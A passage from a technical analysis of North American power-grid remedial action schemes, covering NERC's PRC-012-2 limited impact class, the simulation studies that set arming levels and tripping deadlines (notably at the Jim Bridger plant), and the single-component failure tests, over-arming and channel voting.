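NERC reasons that making a limited impact scheme pass the two single-component tests would complicate its design for little or no gain in reliability. That is plausible for a scheme that protects one small area, since a second channel adds more chances for errors in wiring, settings and maintenance. But the exemption also lets an owner build the scheme with one sensor and one channel, and a fault in either could go unnoticed for twelve years. If a scheme is wrongly classified as limited impact, the network relies on a weaker scheme that its owner checks less often.

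When PRC-012-2 took effect in 2021, NERC recognised schemes as limited impact without a new application if they were already classed as local in the west or as Type III by NPCC. This relaxed the requirements for the western schemes, which had previously needed to tolerate a single failed component. The owner of any other existing scheme had to apply, and NERC asked for evidence that the network would meet the single-component requirements, even though limited impact status would then exempt the scheme from them.

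NERC (2016) prepared an exhibit of real local and Type III schemes when it sought approval for the standard, but the published attachments mark it "Omitted", so outsiders cannot easily check how well those schemes fit the new definition.

### How many schemes there are

The total of 552 schemes in North America combines counts from different years. The counts for seven of the eight regions are from 2011, although NERC published them in 2013. The western count is from WECC's database as of April 2016.

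| Region | Schemes | Share of total | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| West (WECC) | 282 | 51.1% | April 2016 |
| Northeast (NPCC) | 117 | 21.2% | 2011 |
| ReliabilityFirst (Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic) | 47 | 8.5% | 2011 |
| Midwest (MRO) | 36 | 6.5% | 2011 |
| Texas (TRE) | 24 | 4.3% | 2011 |
| Florida (FRCC) | 20 | 3.6% | 2011 |
| Southeast (SERC) | 20 | 3.6% | 2011 |
| Southwest Power Pool (SPP) | 6 | 1.1% | 2011 |

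With the west's own 2011 figure of 192, the total would be 462. Some of the west's increase of 90 schemes in five years could come from better record-keeping rather than new construction, because the subcommittee had paid little attention to local schemes before about 2011. NERC also changed its definition in 2017, so these counts may differ from the number of devices that would qualify now.

In September 2017, *Introduction to Remedial Action Schemes (RAS) in the West* (Henneberg, Paull and Nuthalapati, 2017) listed 185 local schemes, 75 wide area schemes and 19 safety nets in the west. About two-thirds of these 279 schemes were local. If the classifications had not changed by 2021, roughly 185 western schemes became exempt from the single-component tests the day the standard took effect.

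The most common trigger, used by 148 western schemes, was the loss of a line or transformer. Among the schemes, 134 could trip generation and 59 could shed load. The California–Oregon Intertie has one of the most extensive schemes, with detectors, logic and tripping equipment that involve utilities in almost every western state and province. It can split the western grid in two, then trip load in California and generation in the north-west to balance the halves. On 14 April 2017, two of the intertie's 500-kilovolt lines were out for planned work when another line tripped, and the scheme disconnected about 1,300 MW of north-western generation.

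A newer public count by class is hard to find. The list of major western schemes that AESO posted in January 2026 describes their actions path by path but not their classes, and it leaves out the many small schemes that would make up most of a full count.

### FERC's questions about the class

When FERC proposed to approve PRC-012-2 in January 2017, it was concerned that owners might think the exemptions for limited impact schemes also applied to the planning standard, TPL-001-4. After certain contingencies, that standard lets planners cut off at most 75 MW of load beyond what the lost equipment itself served. A scheme that shed 100 MW would fall well below WECC's 300 MW threshold but could still breach this limit. FERC asked how the regions ensured that their local and Type III schemes complied, and whether NERC should define "limited impact" in its glossary.

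NERC replied that the planning standard does not distinguish between types of scheme and that regional controls were already in place. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, thought the question about regional processes was irrelevant but supported a clarification. The New England States Committee on Electricity worried that a clarification could push companies to spend money for no benefit, unless FERC also confirmed that planners may assume schemes work.

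In its final order, FERC ruled that the limited impact label does not exempt anyone from TPL-001-4. It also accepted NERC's assurance about past compliance. FERC had asked for a description of the processes, but its order cites little more than the statement that the schemes had to comply and that controls existed.

NERC, MISO, the Edison Electric Institute and a group of other grid operators opposed a glossary definition of limited impact schemes, while Bonneville and the transmission company ITC wanted one. Bonneville complained that the footnote in PRC-012-2 merely repeats the requirement and does not explain how a limited impact scheme differs from any other. It suggested restricting the class to schemes whose operation or misoperation affects only a local area defined by the owner, with no effect on the bulk network of any adjacent company.

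Bonneville's wording would let owners draw their own boundaries, which is a weakness. But a neighbouring company could dispute a claim of "no effect" more easily than a claim that nothing would cascade, so the rule would probably be stricter in practice.

FERC declined to require a glossary entry because schemes vary too much across North America and only PRC-012-2 uses the term. The first reason is odd, given that the footnote already applies one definition to all of them. The second is more convincing, and FERC said it might reconsider if circumstances changed. It also noted that NERC had not submitted the western and northeastern criteria for approval. Schemes carried over from those regions therefore have exemptions based on definitions that FERC never ruled on.

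### When the network outgrows the class

A scheme's class depends on a study of a particular network, so it can become outdated as the network changes. Suppose the failure of a local scheme would black out a town that uses 270 MW at its peak. If demand grows by 5 per cent a year, the town passes 300 MW in the third year. An evaluation in the first year would find nothing wrong, and the next could be several years away. WECC's old classes gave the owner a 300 MW threshold to watch, but PRC-012-2 has no such threshold, so the planning coordinator has to work out whether losing the town could now set off a larger disturbance.

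NERC requires the planning coordinator to confirm the limited impact label at each five-year evaluation, so every scheme that inherited the label in 2021 should have had its first check by the end of 2025. In the west, owners already had to review the class of their schemes every five years. Giving the job to someone other than the owner is an improvement, but the interval is no shorter.

A neighbouring scheme can change a scheme's class even if demand does not grow. Suppose two limited impact schemes each trip 600 MW, and one voltage disturbance can make both operate wrongly. If the network can cope with losing 600 MW but not 1,200 MW, each scheme will look harmless when studied alone. PRC-012-2 covers this case by requiring that a limited impact scheme not "contribute" to cascading and that the planning coordinator check for harmful interactions. Engineers must still decide which combinations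 to simulate. The 185 local schemes in the west form 17,020 possible pairs, most of them too far apart to matter. The blackout of September 2011 in Arizona and southern California showed that a scheme with a local purpose can worsen a regional disturbance.

Losing the limited impact label can be expensive, because an owner who built the scheme with a single channel may need to add a second and go through a new review. The owner therefore has a reason to argue that the old class still fits, and the planning coordinator may depend on the owner for details of the equipment. The scheme's last test may also be out of date under the new class. If the owner last tested the scheme eight years before it lost the label, that test was recent enough for a limited impact scheme but is two years too old for any other.

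## Simulation studies that set when a scheme arms and how much it trips

Planners use simulations rather than live tests to find out whether a grid would survive tripping 1,200 MW. The same simulations supply the scheme's settings. According to WECC, the designer needs them to determine the conditions that arm the scheme, the contingencies that trigger it, the smallest and largest action it may take, and the time it has to act.

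### From a base case to a setting

Planners start with a base case, a computer model of the whole grid at one moment, such as a hot summer afternoon. It contains the output of every generator, the demand at every substation and the lines in service. Planners then list contingencies and simulate each one without the scheme.

These studies use two kinds of simulation. A power-flow calculation finds the voltages and line loadings after the network has settled, which is enough to show an overload. A transient-stability simulation follows the generators, their controls and the voltages through the disturbance, in steps shorter than a cycle. PowerWorld (2015), which makes simulation software, considers a transient-stability model necessary for actions within milliseconds to a few seconds. Power flow alone is enough for automatic actions that take tens of seconds to minutes.

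When a simulated contingency pushes the network outside its limits, planners lower the power transfer until the network stays within them without the scheme, and that transfer becomes the arming level. Above that level, they increase the amount of generation or load tripped until the results are back within limits, which gives the minimum action. They then repeat the simulation with longer delays to find how late the action can come and still work. A line already out for maintenance can change all of these results.

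The action also has a maximum, because shedding too much load can leave the voltage too high, and tripping too much generation lowers the frequency of the whole western grid. The frequency effect appears 5 to 10 seconds after the event, when a transient study would normally have ended. WECC advises that a scheme should never trip more generation than the largest loss the western grid is planned to withstand, unless it also sheds enough load to cover the excess. Planners normally set the action somewhat above the minimum so that it is still enough if one part of the scheme fails.

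Sometimes a study leads to a very simple setting. *Wide Area Special Protection* describes a western power station whose owners were raising the output of its units, the first by 120 MW. Planners restudied the loss of two units at the higher output and found that the California–Oregon Intertie could overload and that frequency would fall to just under 59.75 Hz. Shedding load equal to the added output solved the problem, so the new scheme had to shed 120 MW.

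### An arming table for the four-unit plant

The four-unit plant needs only a power-flow study if the only problem is overheating on the surviving line. Let P be the plant's export in megawatts before a line trips, with all four units equally loaded. Tripping k units leaves P(1 − k/4), and the surviving line can carry 700 MW. So tripping k units is enough as long as P is at most 700/(1 − k/4).

| Export before the outage | Minimum cut | Units to trip | Most that can remain on the line |
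|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 700 MW | None | 0 | 700 MW |
| 700 to 933 MW | Up to 233 MW | 1 | 700 MW |
| 933 to 1,200 MW | 233 to 500 MW | 2 | 600 MW |

The scheme arms at 700 MW to trip one unit, and above 933 MW it trips a second. Because it can trip only whole units, it often removes more generation than necessary. At 940 MW, tripping one unit would leave 705 MW, which is 5 MW over the limit, so the scheme trips two and leaves 470 MW. If the line can carry a small overload for a few minutes, a planner might let the scheme trip one unit and have the operator remove the last 5 MW.

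The table also depends on the units sharing the load equally. At 1,000 MW, four units producing 250 MW each would require two trips. If two units were producing 300 MW and two 200 MW, tripping one of the larger units would leave exactly 700 MW. A scheme that measures each unit can trip just that one, while a scheme that measures only the total has to trip two.

Real thresholds need a margin for error. If the meter reads 2 per cent low, the flow will be about 714 MW when the display shows 700, so arming at a reading of 680 MW would cover the error. A line also carries less on a hot day. If the limit fell to 650 MW, the scheme would need to arm at 650 MW and trip a second unit from about 867 MW. *Idaho Power RAS* (Vaughn, Schloss and colleagues, 2010) describes a scheme that monitors air temperature along with line flows.

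### Stability and the timing budget

A short circuit close to a power station is harder to study than an overload. The voltage at the fault drops to zero, so the generators can send out little power, but the turbines keep driving them and the rotors speed up. When the breakers remove the faulted line, power flows again and the rotors slow down, but the remaining path has a higher impedance and the rotors swing against the rest of the grid. The swings die away if the plant was exporting little enough; otherwise, the generators fall out of step.

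A textbook equation for one generator connected to a large grid captures the main effect:

M × (acceleration of δ) = Pm − (E × V / X) × sin δ

Here δ is the angle by which the rotor leads the grid, M is the rotor's inertia, and Pm is the power from the turbine. E and V are the voltages at the two ends of the path, and X is the path's reactance, the main part of its impedance. During a nearby fault, V is close to zero, so nearly all the turbine's power accelerates the rotor. After the line opens, X is larger, which lowers the maximum power the path can carry. Tripping some of a plant's units reduces the turbine power feeding that path. A full study solves such equations for all the generators in the model, together with their controls.

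Planners also need a test for an acceptable result. The western planning criterion requires the voltage to recover to more than 80 per cent of its pre-fault value after the breakers clear the fault. At substations that serve customers, the voltage must not stay below 70 per cent of that value for more than 30 cycles, or below 80 per cent for more than two seconds.

The Jim Bridger coal plant in Wyoming is a real counterpart of the four-unit plant. It has four 530 MW units and sends most of its power west over three 345-kilovolt lines. It must reduce its output to 1,300 MW if its remedial action scheme is completely unavailable. For the worst faults, stability studies allowed 5 cycles, or 83 milliseconds, from the start of the fault until the generator's breaker disconnects it. Miller, Schloss and colleagues (2009), in *PacifiCorp’s Jim Bridger RAS*, divide the time for a fault near the plant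 as follows:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Line relays detect the fault | 16 ms |
| Signal travels from another site | None needed |
| Scheme chooses a unit and sends the trip command | 20 ms |
| Generator breaker opens | 25 ms |
| Total | 61 ms (about 3.7 cycles) |

This leaves a margin of about 22 milliseconds, which one slow breaker could use up. The loss of a distant line takes longer to report, but studies showed that the network could tolerate the delay. For some contingencies that threaten voltage stability, Idaho Power's scheme has only 20 milliseconds for its own processing and communication. Vaughn and colleagues report that it takes under 12 milliseconds, most of it for communication.

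Waiting before tripping generation is sometimes better than acting at once. A fault on one of a line's three conductors can spread to the others before the breakers clear it. If the Jim Bridger scheme reacted immediately, it might trip a unit large enough for the single-conductor fault and then have to trip another when the fault spread. Its designers therefore made it wait after a single-conductor fault, since the studies showed that it had more time to act in that case.

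The control-centre computer takes at least four seconds, or 240 cycles, to respond, which is 48 times the Jim Bridger limit. It is still fast enough to calculate arming levels, because power flows usually change slowly before a fault. Only the signals that report the fault or the lost line have to be fast.

### The Jim Bridger studies

The Jim Bridger scheme calculates its arming levels with an equation instead of looking them up in a short table. Every 200 milliseconds it calculates up to 64 levels, each for a particular contingency given the lines already out of service. Each level is a weighted sum of measured power flows, plus a constant and a term for the capacitors that would remain in service on the lines. The weights come from system studies and differ by season.

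The scheme then calculates how much generation to trip:

G = K × (F − AL) − X

F is the net flow west of the plant, AL is the arming level, and K is a coefficient that usually equals one. X is the generation that the scheme has tripped in the last five seconds, which stops it from cutting the same megawatts twice when two lines fail in quick succession. With a hypothetical flow of 2,300 MW, an arming level of 1,900 MW, K equal to one and no recent trips, the scheme would need to trip 400 MW of generation.

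By 2021 a new 500-kilovolt line was bringing wind power from eastern Wyoming to the Jim Bridger plant's substation, while the limit on the path west stayed at 2,400 MW. *Upgrading PacifiCorp’s Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2021) reports the studies behind the revised scheme. The engineers first simulated faults without the scheme to find the critical clearing time, the longest a fault can last and still let the network recover. For a three-phase fault at the plant that took out one 345-kilovolt line, the critical time was 6 cycles with the plant below half output and 4 cycles with it above 90 per cent. Without the scheme, the network failed the western criteria when two of the three lines were lost.

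They then added the scheme and varied both the clearing time and the tripping time. The network stayed stable after the loss of two lines if the coal units tripped within 5 cycles of the start of the fault and the wind farms within 8. At low coal output, changing the tripping times made little difference. At high coal output with little wind, how quickly the fault was cleared mattered as much as the tripping.

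The wind farms are electrically farther from the lost lines, so tripping 1 MW of wind is less effective than tripping 1 MW of coal. One severe fault required tripping about 497 MW. The engineers simulated it twice, tripping that much coal generation in one run and 627 MW of wind in the other, and the voltages were very similar. They concluded that the scheme should trip 1.3 MW of wind for every megawatt of coal it would otherwise trip.

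The actual ratio in that comparison is 1.26, so 1.3 includes a small margin. But the scheme's normal limit on wind tripping is also 627 MW. At a ratio of 1.3, this counts as only 482 MW of coal, slightly less than the 497 MW that the fault requires. By this calculation, tripping wind alone would not quite be enough, although the simulation suggests that it would work. The ratio comes from a small number of simulated conditions, so the designers let operators change it.

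Voltages were slightly worse in the coal case because tripping a coal unit removes the reactive power it supplies. The engineers got the best performance by tripping some of each, with no more than two coal units at a time.

The published results cover a few critical faults in detail, but the full scheme has to handle far more. In *Adaptive RAS/SPS System Settings for Improving Grid Reliability and Asset Utilization*, Fan, Barrett and colleagues (2019) count more than 600 network states and 38 contingencies in the scheme's logic, or at least 22,800 combinations. They found that engineers had set the existing coefficients by experience and manual tuning, which made the scheme very conservative. Restarting a coal unit after an unnecessary trip is expensive, and PacifiCorp's engineers had estimated that better settings would be worth several hundred thousand dollars a year.

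Fan's team at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried to cover the range of conditions more systematically. They began with one base case for summer 2017 and created 11,670 others by changing generation and transfers. They also reduced a year of measurements, 17,520 readings, to 365 representative operating points. For 295 of these points, they found a generated case that matched to within 20 MW. They then raised the westward flow in each matching case in steps of 20 MW until the model had no workable solution.

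The stability simulation started properly for only 116 of the 295 series. Some of the rest failed because the generator and control models in the planning case were inaccurate or out of date. The team used the 116 to fit new arming coefficients by regression. If the failures clustered in particular operating conditions, the new coefficients would be least reliable there. All the cases also came from one summer model, so they may represent the spring or winter network poorly even though the measurements covered the whole year.

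### Schemes that depend on each other

WECC warns that different schemes may count on shedding the same load or generation. Schemes that planners study one at a time can then fall short together. Suppose a town uses 200 MW. One scheme sheds 150 MW there after the loss of a northern line, and another sheds 150 MW there after the loss of a southern line. Both work when simulated separately, but if a storm takes out both lines, the network needs 300 MW of relief and can get only 200 MW. At night, when the town uses 120 MW, neither scheme can deliver its full 150 MW even alone.

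To find this problem, planners have to simulate both contingencies together, at several levels of demand and in either order. They can then give each scheme its own customers to disconnect, or lower the permitted flows whenever both schemes are armed. The hard part is knowing that the two schemes share a load, especially if different companies own them. To find that out, a planner needs access to the database of schemes as well as a good network model.

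Idaho Power's scheme can signal the Jim Bridger scheme to trip 350 MW or 700 MW to relieve lines farther west. The older Jim Bridger logic responded by tripping up to two coal units. Two units running at low output may not add up to 700 MW, so the revised logic also trips wind generation to make up the difference, applying the 1.3 ratio. Engineers studying the Idaho scheme alone could easily have assumed that the full 700 MW was always available.

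The simulation should also include ordinary protection. During a severe swing, low voltage and high current can resemble a short circuit. Relays in the western grid have tripped healthy lines for this reason, which helped outages spread. If a scheme is supposed to act only after automatic reclosing fails, its delay must be longer than the time the breaker stays open before reclosing. Otherwise, the scheme may trip generation for a fault that would have cleared by itself.

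### New kinds of generation and old arming tables

New generation can make an arming calculation wrong, as the wind farms near Jim Bridger show. If the plant produces 1,000 MW while 1,200 MW of wind power arrives from the east, the path west carries about 2,200 MW, but an equation that measured generation by the plant's output alone would count only 1,000 MW. The revised scheme adds the incoming flow to the plant's output and treats that flow as a fifth unit. Before selecting the wind farms for tripping, it also checks that the line from them is in service. If that line is open, the scheme trips only coal units.

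WECC expects the shift to generation connected through inverters, such as solar plants, batteries and many wind turbines, to have little effect on the many schemes that only detect an open line. Schemes that respond to the type of fault are more exposed, because inverters supply much less current to a short circuit than conventional generators do. Relays may take longer to recognise the fault or have trouble identifying its type. The Jim Bridger scheme chooses its action partly by the type of fault. Its relays have 16 milliseconds to respond, and a relay that took 38 milliseconds would use up all the margin in the timing budget.

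Batteries cause a different problem because they can either supply power or draw it. Suppose a battery replaces one unit at the four-unit plant. The three remaining units produce 900 MW and the battery is charging at 100 MW, so the plant exports 800 MW. Under the old table, the scheme trips one unit. If that unit is the battery, the scheme removes a load instead of a generator, and the export rises to 900 MW. It would be better to increase the battery's charging to 200 MW, which would reduce the export to 700 MW without tripping anything. Planners would have to confirm that the battery had room for the extra energy and could respond in time.

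Falling inertia may also shorten the tripping deadline. Tanidir (2025), a doctoral thesis on retuning schemes as conditions change, argues that lower inertia makes power systems harder to control and that fast shifts in generation leave them more vulnerable. In the simplified equation above, halving M would cut the time a rotor takes to reach a given angle during a nearby fault by about 30 per cent. If the deadline shrank in proportion, 5 cycles would become about 3.5, and a scheme that needs 3.7 would be too slow. A real network would not follow the equation exactly, partly because inverters can be programmed to support voltage and frequency, but it is still unsafe to reuse a deadline from an old study without checking it.

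Tanidir proposes reassessing stability online and tuning the scheme to match. This could reduce the number of conditions that planners must foresee, but it would move part of the validation from the planning office to software running in real time. A more modest approach is to monitor more of the network. According to Miller and colleagues, each generation of the Jim Bridger scheme used more information and tripped fewer units, because designers must assume the worst about anything a scheme does not monitor. The additional inputs and logic also require more testing.

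Growing demand can make a scheme's table obsolete as well as change its class. NERC points out that a load-shedding scheme may come to disconnect too much load if it operates inadvertently, while other network changes can leave it shedding too little.

### Errors that more simulation will not find

Planners cannot simulate every combination of outages and loading. With 100 important lines and transformers, there are 4,950 ways for two to be out at once and 161,700 ways for three, and each can occur at many loading levels. Planners study the combinations that seem likely or dangerous, but one they left out can still occur. Treating unfamiliar conditions as the worst case studied gives some protection, but only if no unstudied case is worse.

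Running more simulations does not correct an error in the model, such as a wrong representation of a generator's voltage control. The best check is to simulate a past disturbance and compare the result with recordings. Fan and colleagues compared steady power flows from two sources for several events and found them consistent. That supports the starting point of a simulation but does not test whether the model's generators swing as the real ones do.

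Simulation also misses wiring faults, because planners model the scheme as documented. Even the programmed logic can differ from what the planners intended. At Jim Bridger, planners specified the correct action for each of 130 test cases. When engineers fed the cases into a replica of the controller, they found scenarios in which its actions had to be changed.

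## Failure analysis: one broken part and one unwanted operation

Planning studies usually assume that the scheme works, but R4 of PRC-012-2 also requires the planning coordinator to study what happens when one of the scheme's parts fails. All schemes except limited impact ones must pass tests for inadvertent operation and failure to act.

### The two tests in R4

For the inadvertent-operation test, part 4.1.4, the coordinator assumes that one component malfunctions and sets off the scheme without cause. NERC then requires that:

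- the network remains stable
- cascading does not occur
- lines and other equipment stay within their ratings
- voltages stay within the planners' limits for the period after a contingency, and do not change by more than the planners allow
- the brief voltage swings that follow the action also stay within the planners' limits

In the failure-to-act test (part 4.1.5), the coordinator assumes that the triggering event occurs and that one component fails when the scheme should respond. The network must still meet the performance requirements of TPL-001-4, or its successor, for that event. In NERC's example, a three-phase fault would make a power plant unstable unless a scheme trips one unit. The scheme does not pass if the failure of one relay leaves that unit running and the plant loses stability.

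Extreme events are an exception, because TPL-001-4 sets no performance requirements for them. A scheme built for an extreme event can therefore fail to act without breaching any requirement, so its owner need not duplicate any part of it. The inadvertent-operation test still applies in full, which makes sense because an extreme event may never happen, while a faulty relay could trigger the scheme at any time. Henneberg and Erwin expect the rule to encourage designs in which two of three channels must agree, rather than simple duplication.

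The list for inadvertent operation does not limit how many customers may lose power. NERC reasons that a scheme may shed load only where the planning standard allows it for the contingency, so a mistaken operation should stay within the same allowance. A mistaken operation may shed the same number of megawatts, but the customers lose power for no benefit, and the test does not account for that.

An older version of the standard required the network to withstand an inadvertent operation, whatever the cause. PRC-012-2 covers only inadvertent operations that a single malfunctioning component can produce. An owner can therefore pass either by showing that the network can withstand the action or by designing the scheme so that no single malfunctioning component can trigger it.

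The reliability coordinator decides which parts count as components. NERC's examples include sensors, relays, communications, logic, the direct-current supply and breaker trip coils. Automatic arming counts too, so a scheme with a single export meter could fail the test if a false low reading left the scheme unarmed.

### Over-arming at the four-unit plant

An owner can pass the failure-to-act test without duplicating anything by arming more generation than the scheme needs to trip. At 1,200 MW, the plant must trip two units. If the scheme arms only those two and one breaker sticks, 900 MW remains on a line that can carry 700 MW, and the scheme fails the test. If it arms three and one breaker sticks, the other two still trip and 600 MW remains, which the line can carry.

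The price is a larger inadvertent operation, because one faulty controller could now trip 900 MW. Suppose that the region can lose up to 1,000 MW and still meet all five conditions. Three armed units then pass both tests. But if the owner of the lines later lowers their limit to 550 MW, perhaps after finding that they sag too close to the ground, the plant can no longer pass both at full output:

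| Line limit | Units armed | Left on the line if one breaker sticks | Lost in an inadvertent operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 MW | 2 | 900 MW | 600 MW | Fails to relieve the line |
| 700 MW | 3 | 600 MW | 900 MW | Passes both tests |
| 550 MW | 3 | 600 MW | 900 MW | Fails to relieve the line |
| 550 MW | 4 | 300 MW | 1,200 MW | Loses too much generation |

The cheapest solution may be to reduce exports by 100 MW, to 1,100 MW. Each unit then produces 275 MW, so two successful trips leave exactly 550 MW, and an inadvertent trip of three units loses 825 MW. The plant passes again, but with no margin for meter error.

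Smaller units would also help. A plant producing 1,200 MW from eight 150 MW units could arm six of them. If one breaker stuck, the other five armed units would trip and leave 450 MW online. An inadvertent operation would trip all six and lose 900 MW. Over-arming has to cover the failure of the largest single unit or block of load, so smaller blocks reduce the excess that must be armed.

Over-arming also makes correct operations disconnect more generation or load than necessary. When the original plant lost a line at full output, all three breakers would nearly always work, and the scheme would trip 300 MW too much. WECC accepts this as a safety margin but warns that anything beyond it adds cost and complexity and uses up generating reserve or disconnects more customers. Owners of load-shedding schemes with only one communication channel to each site can also over-arm, provided the extra shedding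 does not cause a new problem.

### Stuck breakers and slower backups

WECC treats a stuck breaker as a credible failure even if the breaker has two trip coils. Two NERC standards used to contain this rule for the west, but NERC has retired them, and according to WECC's 2022 guide, no other standard contains it. NPCC's Directory 7 similarly requires owners of Type I schemes to provide breaker failure protection for every breaker critical to the scheme's action, or to use over-arming or an independent scheme instead.

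Ordinary breaker failure protection opens the breakers around a breaker that has not opened after a delay. This works well for clearing a short circuit, but it may disconnect equipment that the network needs after losing a line. It also does nothing about a breaker that fails to close. Henneberg and Erwin mention a more selective backup, in which the scheme trips the high-voltage side of a transformer if the low-voltage side does not open.

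A scheme may not have time for a second attempt if a breaker sticks. The Jim Bridger scheme needs 61 milliseconds to respond to a fault near the plant, and its deadline is 83 milliseconds. If a second breaker took another 25 milliseconds to open, the total would be 86, even if the scheme detected the stuck breaker instantly. With a deadline that short, the scheme has to trip the extra unit at the same time as the others.

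Overheating leaves more options because NERC accepts an operator as the backup if the operator can act within the time the equipment's ratings allow. Suppose that each line at the four-unit plant can carry 900 MW for 15 minutes. The scheme could then arm only two units, and if one breaker stuck, the operator would have 15 minutes to reduce the plant's output by another 200 MW. The owners would have to show that the operator would notice in time and that the plant could reduce its output that quickly.

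### Voting between channels

Let p be the chance that one detection or logic channel misses a real event and q the chance that it reports a false one, and assume that the channels fail independently.

If either of two channels can trip the units, the scheme fails to trip only when both miss the event. If each channel misses with probability p, the chance of this is p². A false trip requires only one channel to report a false event. If each channel does so with probability q, the chance of a false trip is 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q². With p and q both at 1 per cent, the scheme has a 0.01 per cent chance of failing to trip and a 1.99 per cent chance of a false trip.

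A two-out-of-three set misses an event if at least two of its channels miss it. If each channel independently misses with probability p, the chance that exactly two miss is 3p²(1 − p), because there are three possible pairs, and the chance that all three miss is p³. The total is 3p² − 2p³, which is 0.0298 per cent when p is 1 per cent. The same formula gives the chance of a false trip if p is replaced with q, the probability that a single channel trips falsely.

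The two voting sets in WECC's example of a large scheme, A and B, have separate sensors at both ends of each critical line. If either set can trip the units, the scheme fails only if both sets fail. Each set has a 0.0298 per cent probability of failing, so the probability that both fail is the square of that, about one in 11 million.

The R4 tests consider only the effect of one bad channel, not its probability. If either of two channels can trip the units, the scheme still works with one channel dead, but a false trip signal from one channel can cause an inadvertent operation, so the owner must show that the network can withstand it. If both channels must agree, one false signal cannot trip the units, but one dead channel blocks the scheme. A two-out-of-three arrangement tolerates either fault. The device that counts the votes and the circuits after it still need their own analysis, because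 voting among channels cannot correct a failure in those parts, such as a stuck breaker.

If voting kept any single fault from tripping all four units at the plant with the 550 MW lines, part 4.1.4 would not require the region to withstand the loss of 1,200 MW. The plant would still have to arm all four units, and that loss could still occur if two channels failed together.

The protection is also weaker while a part is out of service. If one of three channels stops responding, the other two must both respond, and the chance of a miss rises to 1.99 per cent. If one sticks in the tripping state, either of the others can complete the vote, and the chance of a false trip rises to 1.99 per cent. Some utilities operate normally when one of two redundant schemes is out, while others soon reduce the permitted flows or switch in a standby. WECC allows both practices. It also calls for an alarm when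 redundant controllers are in different states, such as when one has armed and the other has not.

### Errors that every channel shares

Suppose an engineer enters the plant's arming level as 1,700 MW instead of 700 MW and loads the same settings into all six controllers of the A and B sets. The plant never exports 1,700 MW, so none of the controllers arms. When a line trips at full output, all six give the same wrong result and take no action.

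Even a small chance of such an error removes most of the benefit of extra channels. The last column of this table adds a 0.1 per cent chance, invented for illustration, that a shared error makes every channel miss the event:

| Arrangement | Formula for a miss | Independent failures only | With a 0.1% shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | p | 1% | 1.10% |
| Two channels, either can trip | p² | 0.01% | 0.11% |
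| Two-out-of-three voting | 3p² − 2p³ | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| Two voting sets, either can trip | (3p² − 2p³)² | 0.000009% | 0.10% |

The second voting set would make a miss more than 3,000 times rarer if there were no shared error, but with the shared error it only reduces misses from 0.13 to 0.10 per cent. In that case, the owner would do better to spend the money on checking the logic.

The R4 tests may not catch an error of this kind, because they concern the failure or malfunction of one component, and here every component operates according to its settings. A coordinator could choose to treat the shared program as a component, but NERC's wording doesn't require it. Using different hardware or separate programming teams for the A and B sets would help against programming errors, but not against a wrong arming level that both teams copied from the same planning study.

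Fault tree analysis is a systematic way to look for shared weaknesses. The engineer starts with an unwanted result, such as "the units do not trip", and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. A combination is called a minimal cut set if it is enough to cause the result but would not be if any one failure were removed. If two duplicate controllers share a battery, failure of the battery is one minimal cut set and failure of both controllers is another. R4 in effect requires owners to deal with every cut set that contains a single component.

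Panteli, Crossley and Fitch (2015), in *Design of dependable and secure system integrity protection schemes*, apply this method to the Dinorwig intertrip, a scheme in North Wales, to calculate how long each component must run on average before it fails and before it causes a spurious trip. They write that designers have traditionally put dependability first, so most schemes are fully duplicated. They argue that security now needs more attention because power systems are becoming more complex and uncertain.

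One failure can also disable several schemes if they share a central controller or sensors, and WECC asks designers of such systems to check every scheme that depends on the shared device. Schemes with separate equipment can still set each other off. In *Assessing the risk associated with a high penetration of system integrity protection*, Panteli and Crossley expect this to become more likely as a network gains more schemes, and they propose a procedure for assessing the risk.

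### Parts that owners need not duplicate

Even a scheme that its owner calls fully redundant usually has some single parts. WECC lists several that utility practice allows:

- **The station battery.** The duplicated devices need separately fused circuits, and the battery and charger need alarms, including one for an open battery circuit. Separate batteries are becoming more common at high voltages.
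- **Voltage sensors.** Both sets of equipment can use one sensor if they connect to separate secondary windings.
- **Breaker failure protection.** This is already a backup.
- **Microwave towers, antennas and waveguides.** WECC does not consider their failure credible if the owner maintains them properly.

The treatment of batteries is not entirely consistent. NERC lists the direct-current supply among the parts that owners typically duplicate, and WECC itself lists batteries as a credible source of failure in communication circuits. The case for allowing a single station battery depends on the alarm, because a fault reported to operators within minutes leaves the network exposed for much less time than one found at the next test. That case is weaker for a battery that seems healthy until several breakers draw current from it at once.

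The exemption for towers is also a matter of judgement. A storm that brings down a transmission line could also bring down a nearby tower just when the scheme needs to send its signal. Owners can reduce this risk with a second route, such as optical fibre alongside microwave, although WECC acknowledges that a separate fibre path is too expensive in some places.

### Putting a price on arming

A pass-or-fail test treats a part that fails once a century like one that fails every year. Researchers have tried to add the missing probabilities. *Reliability of special protection systems* (McCalley and Fu, 1999) warned that schemes bring additional risks as operators rely on them more. *Risk assessment for special protection systems* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2002) presented a general procedure for estimating those risks and demonstrated it on a scheme that trips generators to prevent instability.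 The procedure combines a list of the ways each part can fail with a Markov model, which uses failure and repair rates to calculate how much time the scheme spends in each working or failed state.

One use of such a model is to find the loading above which arming is worthwhile. Let L be the cost of the triggering event if the scheme does nothing, and C the cost of tripping the units. The event happens a times a year, an armed scheme trips falsely b times a year, and it misses a real event with probability d. Arming reduces the expected yearly cost if:

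a × (1 − d) × (L − C) > b × C

The left side is the damage the scheme prevents, and the right side is the cost of its false trips. Suppose that a trip costs $1 million, the scheme misses 1 per cent of events, and it trips falsely once in 20 years. If the triggering event happens once a year, arming pays when the event would otherwise cost more than $1.05 million. If the event happens once a century, that threshold rises to $6.05 million. An owner could not leave a scheme unarmed on these grounds if the network needed it to meet TPL-001-4, but the operator could reduce the flow until the network no longer needed the scheme.

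Many operators avoid the decision by keeping their schemes permanently in service. *Quantifying the reliability level of system integrity protection schemes* explains, in another analysis of the Dinorwig intertrip, that this reduces the chance of faulty software or a forgetful operator leaving a scheme unarmed. But if the four-unit plant exported more than 700 MW for only 1,000 hours a year, permanent arming would expose it to false trips for nearly nine times as long as arming only during those hours.

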